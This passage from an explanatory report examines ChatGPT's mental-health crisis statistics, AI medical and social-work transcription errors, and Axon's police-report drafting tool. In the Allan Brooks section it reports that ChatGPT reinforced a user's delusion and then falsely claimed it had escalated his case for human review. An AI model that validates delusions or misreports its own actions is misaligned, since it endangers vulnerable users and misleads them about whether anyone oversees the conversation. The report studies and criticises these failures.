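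OpenAI says these estimates are initial and may change materially. The signs are hard to measure mainly because they are so rare, a problem OpenAI compares to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people and a test is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also 9,999 who are healthy.

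The same arithmetic applies to a system that flags users. Let $\pi$ be the true share of users who show the signs, *s* the share of those users whom the system catches (its recall), and *f* the share of all other users whom it flags by mistake. The total share flagged is

$$F = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

If 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, and the system catches half of the real cases with no false alarms, the true share is 0.14%, or about 1.1 million people. If it instead catches 90% of the real cases but wrongly flags one user in 2,000, the true share is about 0.022%, or 178,000 people. In its announcement, OpenAI gives neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate, and does not explain whether it corrected for them. It acknowledges only that catching a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false alarms.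 The true number could be higher or lower than 560,000, which is at best a rough guide to scale.

OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to grade it. On its automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of responses that met its standards rose from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5 to 92% for the new one, so failures fell by almost 90%. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on such conversations, they found only 39% fewer failures. The two comparisons start from different models, but I would expect a model to score higher on a test based on the guides used to train it.

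The clinicians also agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases. Two people choosing at random between two equally likely verdicts would agree half the time.

OpenAI estimated that substandard responses in live traffic fell by 65% to 80%. It did not publish the starting rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many of the 560,000 people received a poor answer. As a result of the exercise, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-deployment tests for new models.

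### What a weekly rate leaves out

Like the findings on heavy users, the rates do not show whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's condition, since a growing user base will include more people who were already unwell. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time, or compare them with similar people who do not use ChatGPT, to distinguish those who were already unwell from those who became unwell through using it. Even if the rate among users were lower than in the general population, ChatGPT could still have pushed some of them into a crisis.

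Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk. They think people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population, are especially vulnerable to constant validation. But that range covers people who may be susceptible, most of whom presumably never have a crisis.

OpenAI also did not report what happened to the people it counted. A user who wrote about a suicide plan may have called a friend that evening, gone to hospital or died, and the conversation may contain no record of it. A weekly rate also doesn't measure how many different people are affected over a longer period. The total for a year would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, but about 29 million if they were different people each week.

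By November 2025, The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. This count isn't comparable with OpenAI's 560,000 because the two measure different things. The reporters counted crises over many months, but only those they could trace and that somebody was willing to talk about. OpenAI counted possible signs of crisis in a week's text, without knowing the outcome. Its figure would include a man who was already ill and got good advice from ChatGPT, while the newspaper's would not. The reporters might also find someone OpenAI missed because its detection system had classified a delusion as enthusiasm for mathematics.

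### Allan Brooks's attempts to report his case

Companies can also learn about harm from users who report it. In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented a mathematical formula that could break the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. During the delusion, which lasted nearly a month, ChatGPT urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam.

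Brooks later shared his transcripts, more than a million words, with Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who remembered the distressed Replika users. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him and he tried to alert OpenAI.

Brooks first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. The chatbot replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and a few hours later it said that the conversation had been marked for human review as a high-severity incident. ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. An imaginary reporting channel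 can do more harm than no channel, because a user who trusts it may stop looking for a real one.

Brooks did not trust it and wrote to OpenAI's support team, offering his full transcripts. After an automated screening message, the team explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. When Brooks asked for his report to be sent to the safety or legal team, he received a general text about hallucination and advice to give bad responses a thumbs down. A third attempt, with files of excerpts, also failed.

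Adler has some sympathy for the support team, which handles an enormous volume of questions and includes many people not equipped to deal with a crisis. But Brooks was offering a complete conversation and an account of what it had done to him, and OpenAI's later statistics included neither.

Adler also reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks. Software could therefore have detected a problem when OpenAI was not looking for psychological distress. One case cannot show how many others the tools would have caught, or how many harmless conversations they would have flagged.

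### When staff read the conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI said that when its software detects a user planning to harm others, the company sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers who can ban accounts. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may inform the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes another route, in which people report a chat that someone has shared with them and a trained team helps review it. This would catch a disturbing conversation shared among friends, but a person like Brooks talks to the chatbot alone.

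A case from June 2025 shows that OpenAI's response to a worrying conversation depends heavily on the threshold its reviewers use. A user in British Columbia had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. Barrientos reports in *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?* that a dozen employees saw the material and debated whether to alert the Canadian authorities. Managers decided that the material did not amount to a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm", and they banned the account without telling the police.

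On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed eight people, including five students and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. The user also wounded 27 others and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called the company's earlier silence "very disturbing" and summoned its safety team to Ottawa.

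Barrientos draws on other outlets' reports, so the details of the internal debate are less certain than the sequence of events. If Barrientos is right, OpenAI noticed the danger eight months before the attack, then banned the user's account and could no longer see what the user wrote there. It is less clear whether calling the police would have prevented the attack. The police already knew of the user's mental health problems and had once seized firearms, but they had not traced one of the weapons used in the attack.

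Judging the threshold fairly would also require knowing how many people write similar things to ChatGPT and never hurt anyone. A lower threshold would lead police to visit more of these people, and police visits carry risks for people in crisis.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* also describes a tiny group of reviewers who have to search millions of messages and cannot keep up. This is plausible, because a reviewer who spends five minutes on each conversation gets through only 480 in a 40-hour week. At that speed, reading one conversation from each of the 1.2 million weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning would take 2,500 reviewers. OpenAI has not promised to do this, and most adults in distress get a response only from software.

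Teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's are an exception. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that the company may notify the parents if its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. OpenAI also switches conversations that show acute distress to models it considers better suited to them.

### Safety summaries and alerts to parents

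In May 2026 OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about signs of serious risk in a user's earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. For example, if a user described a suicide plan on Monday and asked an ordinary-looking question about a medicine on Wednesday, the note could prompt a more careful answer. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary and how much earlier context to consider.

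OpenAI reports that the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. In simulated long conversations, the wider set of updates improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The second gain may be smaller only because the model was already doing better in those cases. As OpenAI describes them, the summaries change what ChatGPT writes and do not alert another person.

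Alerts were part of a different product, ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. It added protections for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert arrived. One tester posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and other attempts lasted 30 minutes and an hour, according to Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*.

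According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI objected that linking accounts and activating alerts can each take hours, so most of the testing may have ended too early. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. If 13 independent tests produce no alert, the true alert rate for such conversations is below about 21%, with 95% confidence. If only six of the accounts were fully active, that upper limit rises to 39%. Both limits are low for a feature that parents may rely on in an emergency.

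Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the Youth AI Safety Institute suspected that the alerts depend on accumulated history. A system that sends alerts only after a pattern appears will raise fewer false alarms, but it will miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis.

On the day these tests appeared, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. They average under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. But many chats end within any given five minutes, so the reminder's effect is unknown without a comparison group. The figures Geo News gives from the report cover time spent and study habits rather than distress.

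It is unclear whether OpenAI or any other developer has published newer prevalence rates. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the October 2025 rates, 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. But the users, the model and the definitions may all have changed, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable.

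More recent tests examine how models respond to people in distress. Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from several developers. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond significantly better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggle with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 mental health experts, extends testing to everyday stress and difficult relationships. Better responses could reduce harm even if the number of users in distress stays the same.

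### The privacy objection

All of this involves examining conversations that users may have thought were private. Sarah, whose work the Pulitzer Center investigation describes, used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. False alarms make the intrusion worse, because reviewers would also read the conversations of users who show none of the signs. In the earlier example, where the system wrongly flags one user in 2,000, these are about seven in ten of the users flagged. Users, including some who have told nobody else, may also stop confiding in the chatbot if they expect a stranger or the police to read what they write.

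Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI, warned that ChatGPT's users had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She was objecting to the possible use of that archive for advertising, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous*. Her concern is also relevant to safety reviews, because a system that detects mania or suicidal intent produces information that could hurt the user if used for another purpose. The limits on how long OpenAI keeps safety summaries, and on what it uses them for, are therefore important protections.

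Laura Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide in February 2025 after discussing her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. In October 2026, Reiley urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died, according to Giacomazzo in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*.

Such access would connect conversations with outcomes, which the October 2025 estimates could not do. Researchers would also need conversations from similar users who survived, to tell which features of the chats made a difference. Consent would be a problem, since the dead cannot give it and relatives may disagree. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states had subpoenaed OpenAI by June 2026 in an inquiry into user safety, so state investigators may see internal records sooner than researchers do.

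## Transcription tools in hospitals, clinics and social work

AI tools that listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes, often called AI scribes, have spread quickly because they save clinicians and social workers hours of typing. Their notes are fluent even where they are wrong, so a reader cannot spot the errors from the style. The recording may also be gone before anyone suspects an error. OpenAI, by contrast, could estimate how many ChatGPT users were in distress because it still had their conversations.

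### How a transcript can contain words nobody said

Older speech recognition systems used one component to match sounds and another to estimate which words were likely to follow each other. Most advanced systems now do both with a single model. A well-known example is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio.

Whisper writes its transcript in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If *x* is the audio and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens, the model gives a transcript the probability

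$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x)$$

Each new token depends on both the audio and the words already written. When someone speaks clearly, the audio leaves little doubt about the next word. During a pause, the audio contains almost no information, and the model tends to write whatever usually followed such words in its training data. An invented word then becomes part of the input for the next one, so word-by-word generation amplifies the problem, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025).

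In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) describe a speaker who said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter" and added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl. When the researchers ran the same recording again, the extra text was about egg wash. Other transcripts ended with "Thank you for watching!", presumably because the training data included captions from online videos.

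The usual measure of a transcript's quality is its word error rate,

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where *S* counts the wrong words, *D* the missing words, *I* the added words and *N* the words people actually spoke. If nobody speaks, *N* is zero and the formula gives no result, so a test based on it leaves out silence, where invention is especially likely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment in which a later version of Whisper wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. Much of that text was filler, such as repeated acknowledgements and applause markers. The error rate also gives every word the same weight, so a wrong drug name costs no more than "violence" written for "violins".

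A scribe then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note with headings such as history, examination and plan. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, points out that this step requires judging what is clinically relevant and what the note can safely leave out. The note can therefore omit the patient's depression or list a treatment the doctor decided against, even if the transcript is perfect.

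### Whisper's invented sentences and Nabla's erased recordings

Koenecke and her colleagues carried out the first large outside evaluation of Whisper, using almost 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran each segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, so the researchers looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the person had said, then checked these by hand.

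The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invented text that was identical in both runs. Of the 312 transcripts that contained invented text, they judged 38% to be harmful. Some of these included invented violence or sexual content, while others included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or text that imitated a video presenter. One added a "terror knife" and several killings to a story about a boy and an umbrella. The researchers were judging the harm such text could do in a real record, since nobody used these transcripts to make a decision.

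Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. People with aphasia pause more, and on average 41% of the time in their segments contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others. In the researchers' statistical model, an increase from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of a hallucination by

$$e^{0.951\times(0.41-0.15)}\approx 1.28$$

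Pauses therefore explain much of the difference between the groups, though perhaps not all of it. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that very elderly people and non-native speakers face a similar disadvantage, but did not test this.

At a rate of 1.4% per segment, a ten-minute consultation of 60 segments would have a 57% chance of containing at least one hallucination, assuming errors occur independently. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the researchers retested the 187 segments that had produced hallucinations, and only 12 still did. If those 12 were the only ones left among the 13,140, the chance for the consultation would fall to about 5%. But a new check of 250 random segments found one new hallucination, so there were probably others.

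The same arithmetic helps explain the alarming reports in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, an Associated Press article by Burke and Schellmann (2024). (Schellmann also co-wrote the Whisper study.) For example, a University of Michigan researcher found hallucinations in eight of every ten public-meeting transcripts he inspected. A meeting contains hundreds of sentences, so the rate per sentence could still be low.

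OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" and in decisions where errors could have serious consequences. But Whisper is open-weight, and one version had 4.2 million downloads in a single month. OpenAI could not enforce its warning on those users, and it was up to each deployer to decide whether its use was too risky.

Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, trained Whisper further on medical language and built a scribe on it. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the scribe, which had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Nabla told Burke and Schellmann that it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem. The scribe required clinicians to edit and approve each note, although the company said this could change.

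Nabla also erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", according to its chief technology officer. Consultations are extremely private, and a deleted recording can't leak. But William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Without the audio, a clinician who later doubts a sentence in the note has only memory to check it against, and a patient who disputes it has no proof. Neither Nabla nor an outside researcher could sample the 7 million visits to measure how often the tool had invented something.

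Nabla instead uses clinicians' edits as a signal of errors. Edits are easy to collect and come from people who were in the room, but their number depends on how carefully those people read the drafts. In a hypothetical case where 10% of drafts contain an error and clinicians correct 80% of these, Nabla would see corrections in 8% of drafts, and 2% would enter the record with the error. If clinicians came to trust the tool and caught only 40% of the errors, corrections would fall to 4% of drafts and uncorrected errors would rise to 6%. The tool would appear to make half as many errors, although three times as many would enter the record. Recordings of even a few hundred consultations, from patients who agreed to it, would let Nabla check whether corrections fell because the tool improved or because clinicians read less carefully.

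The method in *Calm-Whisper* cut Whisper's hallucinations on recordings without speech by more than 80% and left its accuracy on speech intact. But *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained newer speech models on Whisper's transcripts. Whisper's faults can therefore pass to products that do not use it.

### Ontario's two test recordings

Public buyers can test scribes before doctors use them, as Ontario did. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors, and doctors, nurses and therapists could buy scribes from them starting in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the agency had chosen the vendors.

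Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. The bidders' systems produced notes, which medical professionals compared with the recordings. All 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with errors.

- Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented content. Some added a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody had mentioned, and one kind of note stated that there were "no masses found".
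- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of these did so in both.

Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. A system that makes a mistake in a third of its notes still has a 44% chance of producing two notes without one. The bidders also produced the notes offline, with no evaluator watching, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. With five independent attempts at each recording, the same system would have a 99% chance of producing at least one error-free note for each. The bidders had to attest that they had not edited the notes. All 20 submitted notes with mistakes, so there is little sign that they chose carefully among several attempts.

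These errors counted for little in the evaluation of bids. Bidders first declared that they met the mandatory requirements, and Supply Ontario then scored each bidder out of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
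| Clinical format, such as templates and multiple speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Business matters, such as training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Outside audit of security controls | 20 | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

The pass mark was 371 out of 530 points, with no minimum for any single criterion. A bidder that scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security could still get 437 points (530 − 20 − 10 − 63), or 407 if it also scored zero for the outside audit and the threat and privacy assessments. A bidder with no presence in Ontario could get at most 371 (530 − 159), so it needed full marks on everything else to pass.

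The average accuracy score was 12 out of 20, and no approved vendor is known to have scored zero. But a vendor with a zero for accuracy and average scores on everything else would still have passed, with 393 points. The accuracy test could therefore have changed the outcome only for bidders close to the pass mark.

Supply Ontario rejected the Auditor General of Ontario's recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight. It argued that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together already gave them enough weight. This argument is less convincing because the agency relied on vendors' own declarations that they met the mandatory requirements and did not verify them. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, require bias test results and consider live demonstrations. The provincial ministry responsible for AI accepted all five recommendations addressed to it, but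 these concerned other matters, such as civil servants' use of chatbots.

Guidelines tell Ontario's doctors to review each note, but the scribes were not required to make doctors confirm that they had. Supply Ontario said it would look into whether future products could require this. The auditors warned that inaccurate notes could lead to harmful treatment, but they reported no cases of a scribe harming a patient. They had examined how the province bought the tools, not what happened to patients afterward. They did describe one privacy breach, which happened before the list existed. An unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information at a hospital meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

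### Errors in notes from real consultations

The University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe with real patients in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and assessed the drafts of 356. The physicians looked for omissions, hallucinations, real information in the wrong place, and bias, and rated how dangerous each error would be if nobody corrected it.

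Of the 356 drafts reviewed, 18% had omissions and 11.5% had hallucinations. About two thirds had no problems. But 19 drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that could have caused serious harm. These errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. If the 356 drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error this serious.

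The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and judged the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They could easily have overlooked a missing detail if they had forgotten it too. The drafts also date from 2024, and newer models may do better. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of another medical group, also relied on clinicians checking their own notes, and describes independent validation as difficult because the models are proprietary.

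The Davis figures are also relevant to Nabla's use of edits. The vendor supplied data for 960 notes, of which physicians left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Differences that large must partly reflect personal style and patience, so the amount of editing is a poor guide to the number of errors. If serious errors were as common in the unchanged notes as in the assessed drafts, about eight unchanged notes would have entered the record with a serious error. The true number may be lower, because physicians are presumably more likely to leave good drafts unchanged.

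Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested newer products in *One note in three* and compared the notes with full transcripts, but they had no real patients. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 flagged possible errors. The same model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reviewed them, with instructions to reject any finding they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. The review upheld at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products reported the patient's history as a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the clinician had said that an examination was impossible.

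The 31.3% rate depends heavily on the standard of review. On a sample of the notes, the researchers confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors using the strict instruction and 79.0% using a lenient one. The share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. In a blind check of 21 confirmed and nine rejected errors, a physician on the team agreed with 20 of the confirmed ones but also considered all nine rejected ones real. The strict count therefore seems to contain few false alarms but miss some real errors. It also includes invented names and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might get right. Without these, the rate is 24.8%.

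Error rates in AI notes need to be compared with those in notes that people write unaided, since tired doctors also forget things. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes of the same visits. They also cite a comparison of eleven scribes with human note-takers in which the human notes were better on every measure. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments, and the AI notes scored higher overall (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40). They were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate, so a reader may well prefer the AI note even though it may be more likely to contain something false.

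Some errors get past the clinician. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found wrong drug names and diagnoses in National Health Service (NHS) records, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who learned from a medical letter that she had supposedly taken a drug she had never used. She had agreed to the AI transcription and noticed the mistake herself, which a patient can do only by reading the letter.

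*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic where an AI scribe changed the stomach medicine pantoprazole to "plantenzorg", or plant care. The same scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. A cardiologist reading quickly would probably notice the plant care error but could miss the chemotherapy advice because it fits the patient's history. The clinic also spent about 30% less time on documentation per visit, which helps explain why doctors want these tools despite the errors.

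The Auditor General of Ontario cited the United Kingdom as a model because NHS England had told hospitals in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. But Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device. The guidance may have had little effect, or the Auditor General and Stanciuc may define regulation differently.

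None of these studies and reports shows that an AI scribe's error injured a patient, and such a case would be hard to recognise. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose a year later because of an error in the note may not know that AI drafted it, and the recording may no longer exist by then. Reporting duties also differ between countries.

### Social workers and the people in their care

A false sentence in a social work record can influence whether a child stays with a family. British councils have nonetheless adopted transcription tools quickly, and 85 local authorities were using the same tool in 2025. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports on a study of 17 councils by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. The researchers conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with managers and technical experts.

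Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the study, said in CELCIS's webinar on children's services, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. They felt more present in conversations without a laptop between them and the family, and one used the time she saved to ask children about things like their day at school. Social workers spend only around 20% of their week in direct contact with the people they support, so even a modest saving could be valuable.

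The social workers had also seen serious errors. One tool wrote that a person had symptoms of suicidal ideation, although nobody had mentioned this in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed it. Other records contained the wrong names, or discussed the weather and someone's pets when the important matter was the intense arguments between a child's parents. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

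Councils made social workers responsible for catching these problems, but there was little agreement on what a proper check involves. Some skimmed the text for two minutes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Because checking reduces the time saved, a council that sees large savings might have an excellent tool or staff who barely check the notes.

None of the 39 people interviewed said that errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. These accounts can't all be accurate, and people can't reliably report errors they overlooked. The interviews show that false content occurs and that some of it probably reaches official files, but they can't show how often, because the sample was small and most of the people in it had chosen to use the tools.

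Most of the councils' evaluations measured efficiency, such as hours saved, and few examined the quality of the records or the effects on people in care. Councils often bought the tools to cope with a shortage of staff and money, and had to show that the purchase paid off. Some with more resources evaluated the tools thoroughly and involved people who had been in care. But councils had no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy or bias to help them choose the safest one. The institute called the general approach to evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

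Stephen Morgan, director of social work at Dumfries and Galloway, a rural council in Scotland, told the same CELCIS webinar that children and families staff had been working an average of nine unpaid hours a week. The council tried a tool called Magic Notes in its adult protection team, where staff saved up to nine hours a week on administration. It then trained 1,100 people, of whom about 300 became regular users. Every note needs a human edit, and managers check that records are personal to the child or family.

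Morgan compares the tool to a dictaphone with a typewriter built in. That describes the transcription, but the tool also selects which parts of a conversation to keep. The council plans to measure again how staff spend their time after a full year of use, which should show whether they have more time for families. Checking whether the records are right would require comparing some notes with their recordings.

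People who depend on social care seem to care a great deal about whether social workers check AI-generated summaries. Jed Meers of the University of York gave carers in England one of three descriptions of a needs assessment, in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Ratings were much lower on almost every question when no check was mentioned. With a check, the carers thought the AI version was at least as good as handwritten notes on some points, including transparency, but worse on privacy and on being treated as a person. However, they were judging only a description and could not tell how long the social worker had spent on the check.

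Some councils have banned the tools from statutory work, and some police forces do not allow them in meetings with social workers and children because of doubts about accuracy. Elsewhere, the notes can be used as evidence in court. Bruff asked how much weight a judge should give to an AI-drafted record, and who is accountable if a false sentence leads to the wrong decision about someone's care. At present the social worker signs the record and takes responsibility for it, including for faults in a model that neither they nor the council could test.

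## Police reports drafted by AI: Axon's Draft One

Like the social workers, many American police officers now sign records drafted by software. The best-known product is Draft One, launched in April 2024 by Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras. Police forces keep body-camera recordings as evidence, so a doubtful sentence should be easier to check than one in a hospital note whose audio is gone. But at first Axon kept no copy of the text Draft One generated.

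### From the camera to the courtroom

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how officers use the software to draft reports. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the recordings, the type of incident, the severity of any charge, whether there was an arrest, and a length between about 200 and 800 words, and can also type or dictate extra details for the software to include.

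Axon sends the transcript and these details, along with its own instructions, to a general-purpose language model through the API. In 2024 the model was OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024). The model does not receive the video, so if an officer sees a knife and nobody mentions it, the draft will leave it out unless the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see while on the scene. Where the transcript lacks something the report needs, the model inserts a bracketed placeholder.

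The officer must fill in or remove every placeholder and correct any mistakes. The officer then types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, that it matches their recollection and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. Officers who use another company's records system can copy up to half of the text into it, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign.

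Police forces can switch on further safeguards. One requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Moving words and filling in placeholders both count as changes, so an officer can meet a 10% minimum on a 400-word draft by adding 40 words of names and descriptions, without correcting anything. Another setting inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. Deleting them shows that the officer read the draft, but an officer can spot them without remembering the incident.

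By default, Draft One does not draft reports on felonies or incidents that led to an arrest, but a police force can lift the restriction. Police in Boulder, Colorado, started with minor incidents. After prosecutors praised the reports, the police extended the tool to all incidents, including a violent domestic case and a sexual assault, according to the US Justice Department's COPS Office. 404 Media found that a Texas sergeant used Draft One in a case where police had searched for a woman who had taken abortion medication.

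Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors read it when deciding whether to charge someone, and it influences whether a judge finds probable cause, whether the accused stays in jail before trial, and what plea bargain the prosecutor offers. Most convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so in many cases no lawyer questions the officer about the report under oath.

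If a case goes to trial, the officer may have to testify a year later. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for justice professionals, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn said one of the worst outcomes would be an officer telling the court, "the AI wrote that, I signed it". Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer, argued on the same podcast that people remember less of a report they have reviewed than of one they have written. This is plausible, but he based it on general research and experience rather than a test of officers' testimony.

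### What OpenAI and Axon tested

OpenAI does not appear to have published any test of its model on police reports. Axon described its own studies in *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), which it posted on the day of the launch.

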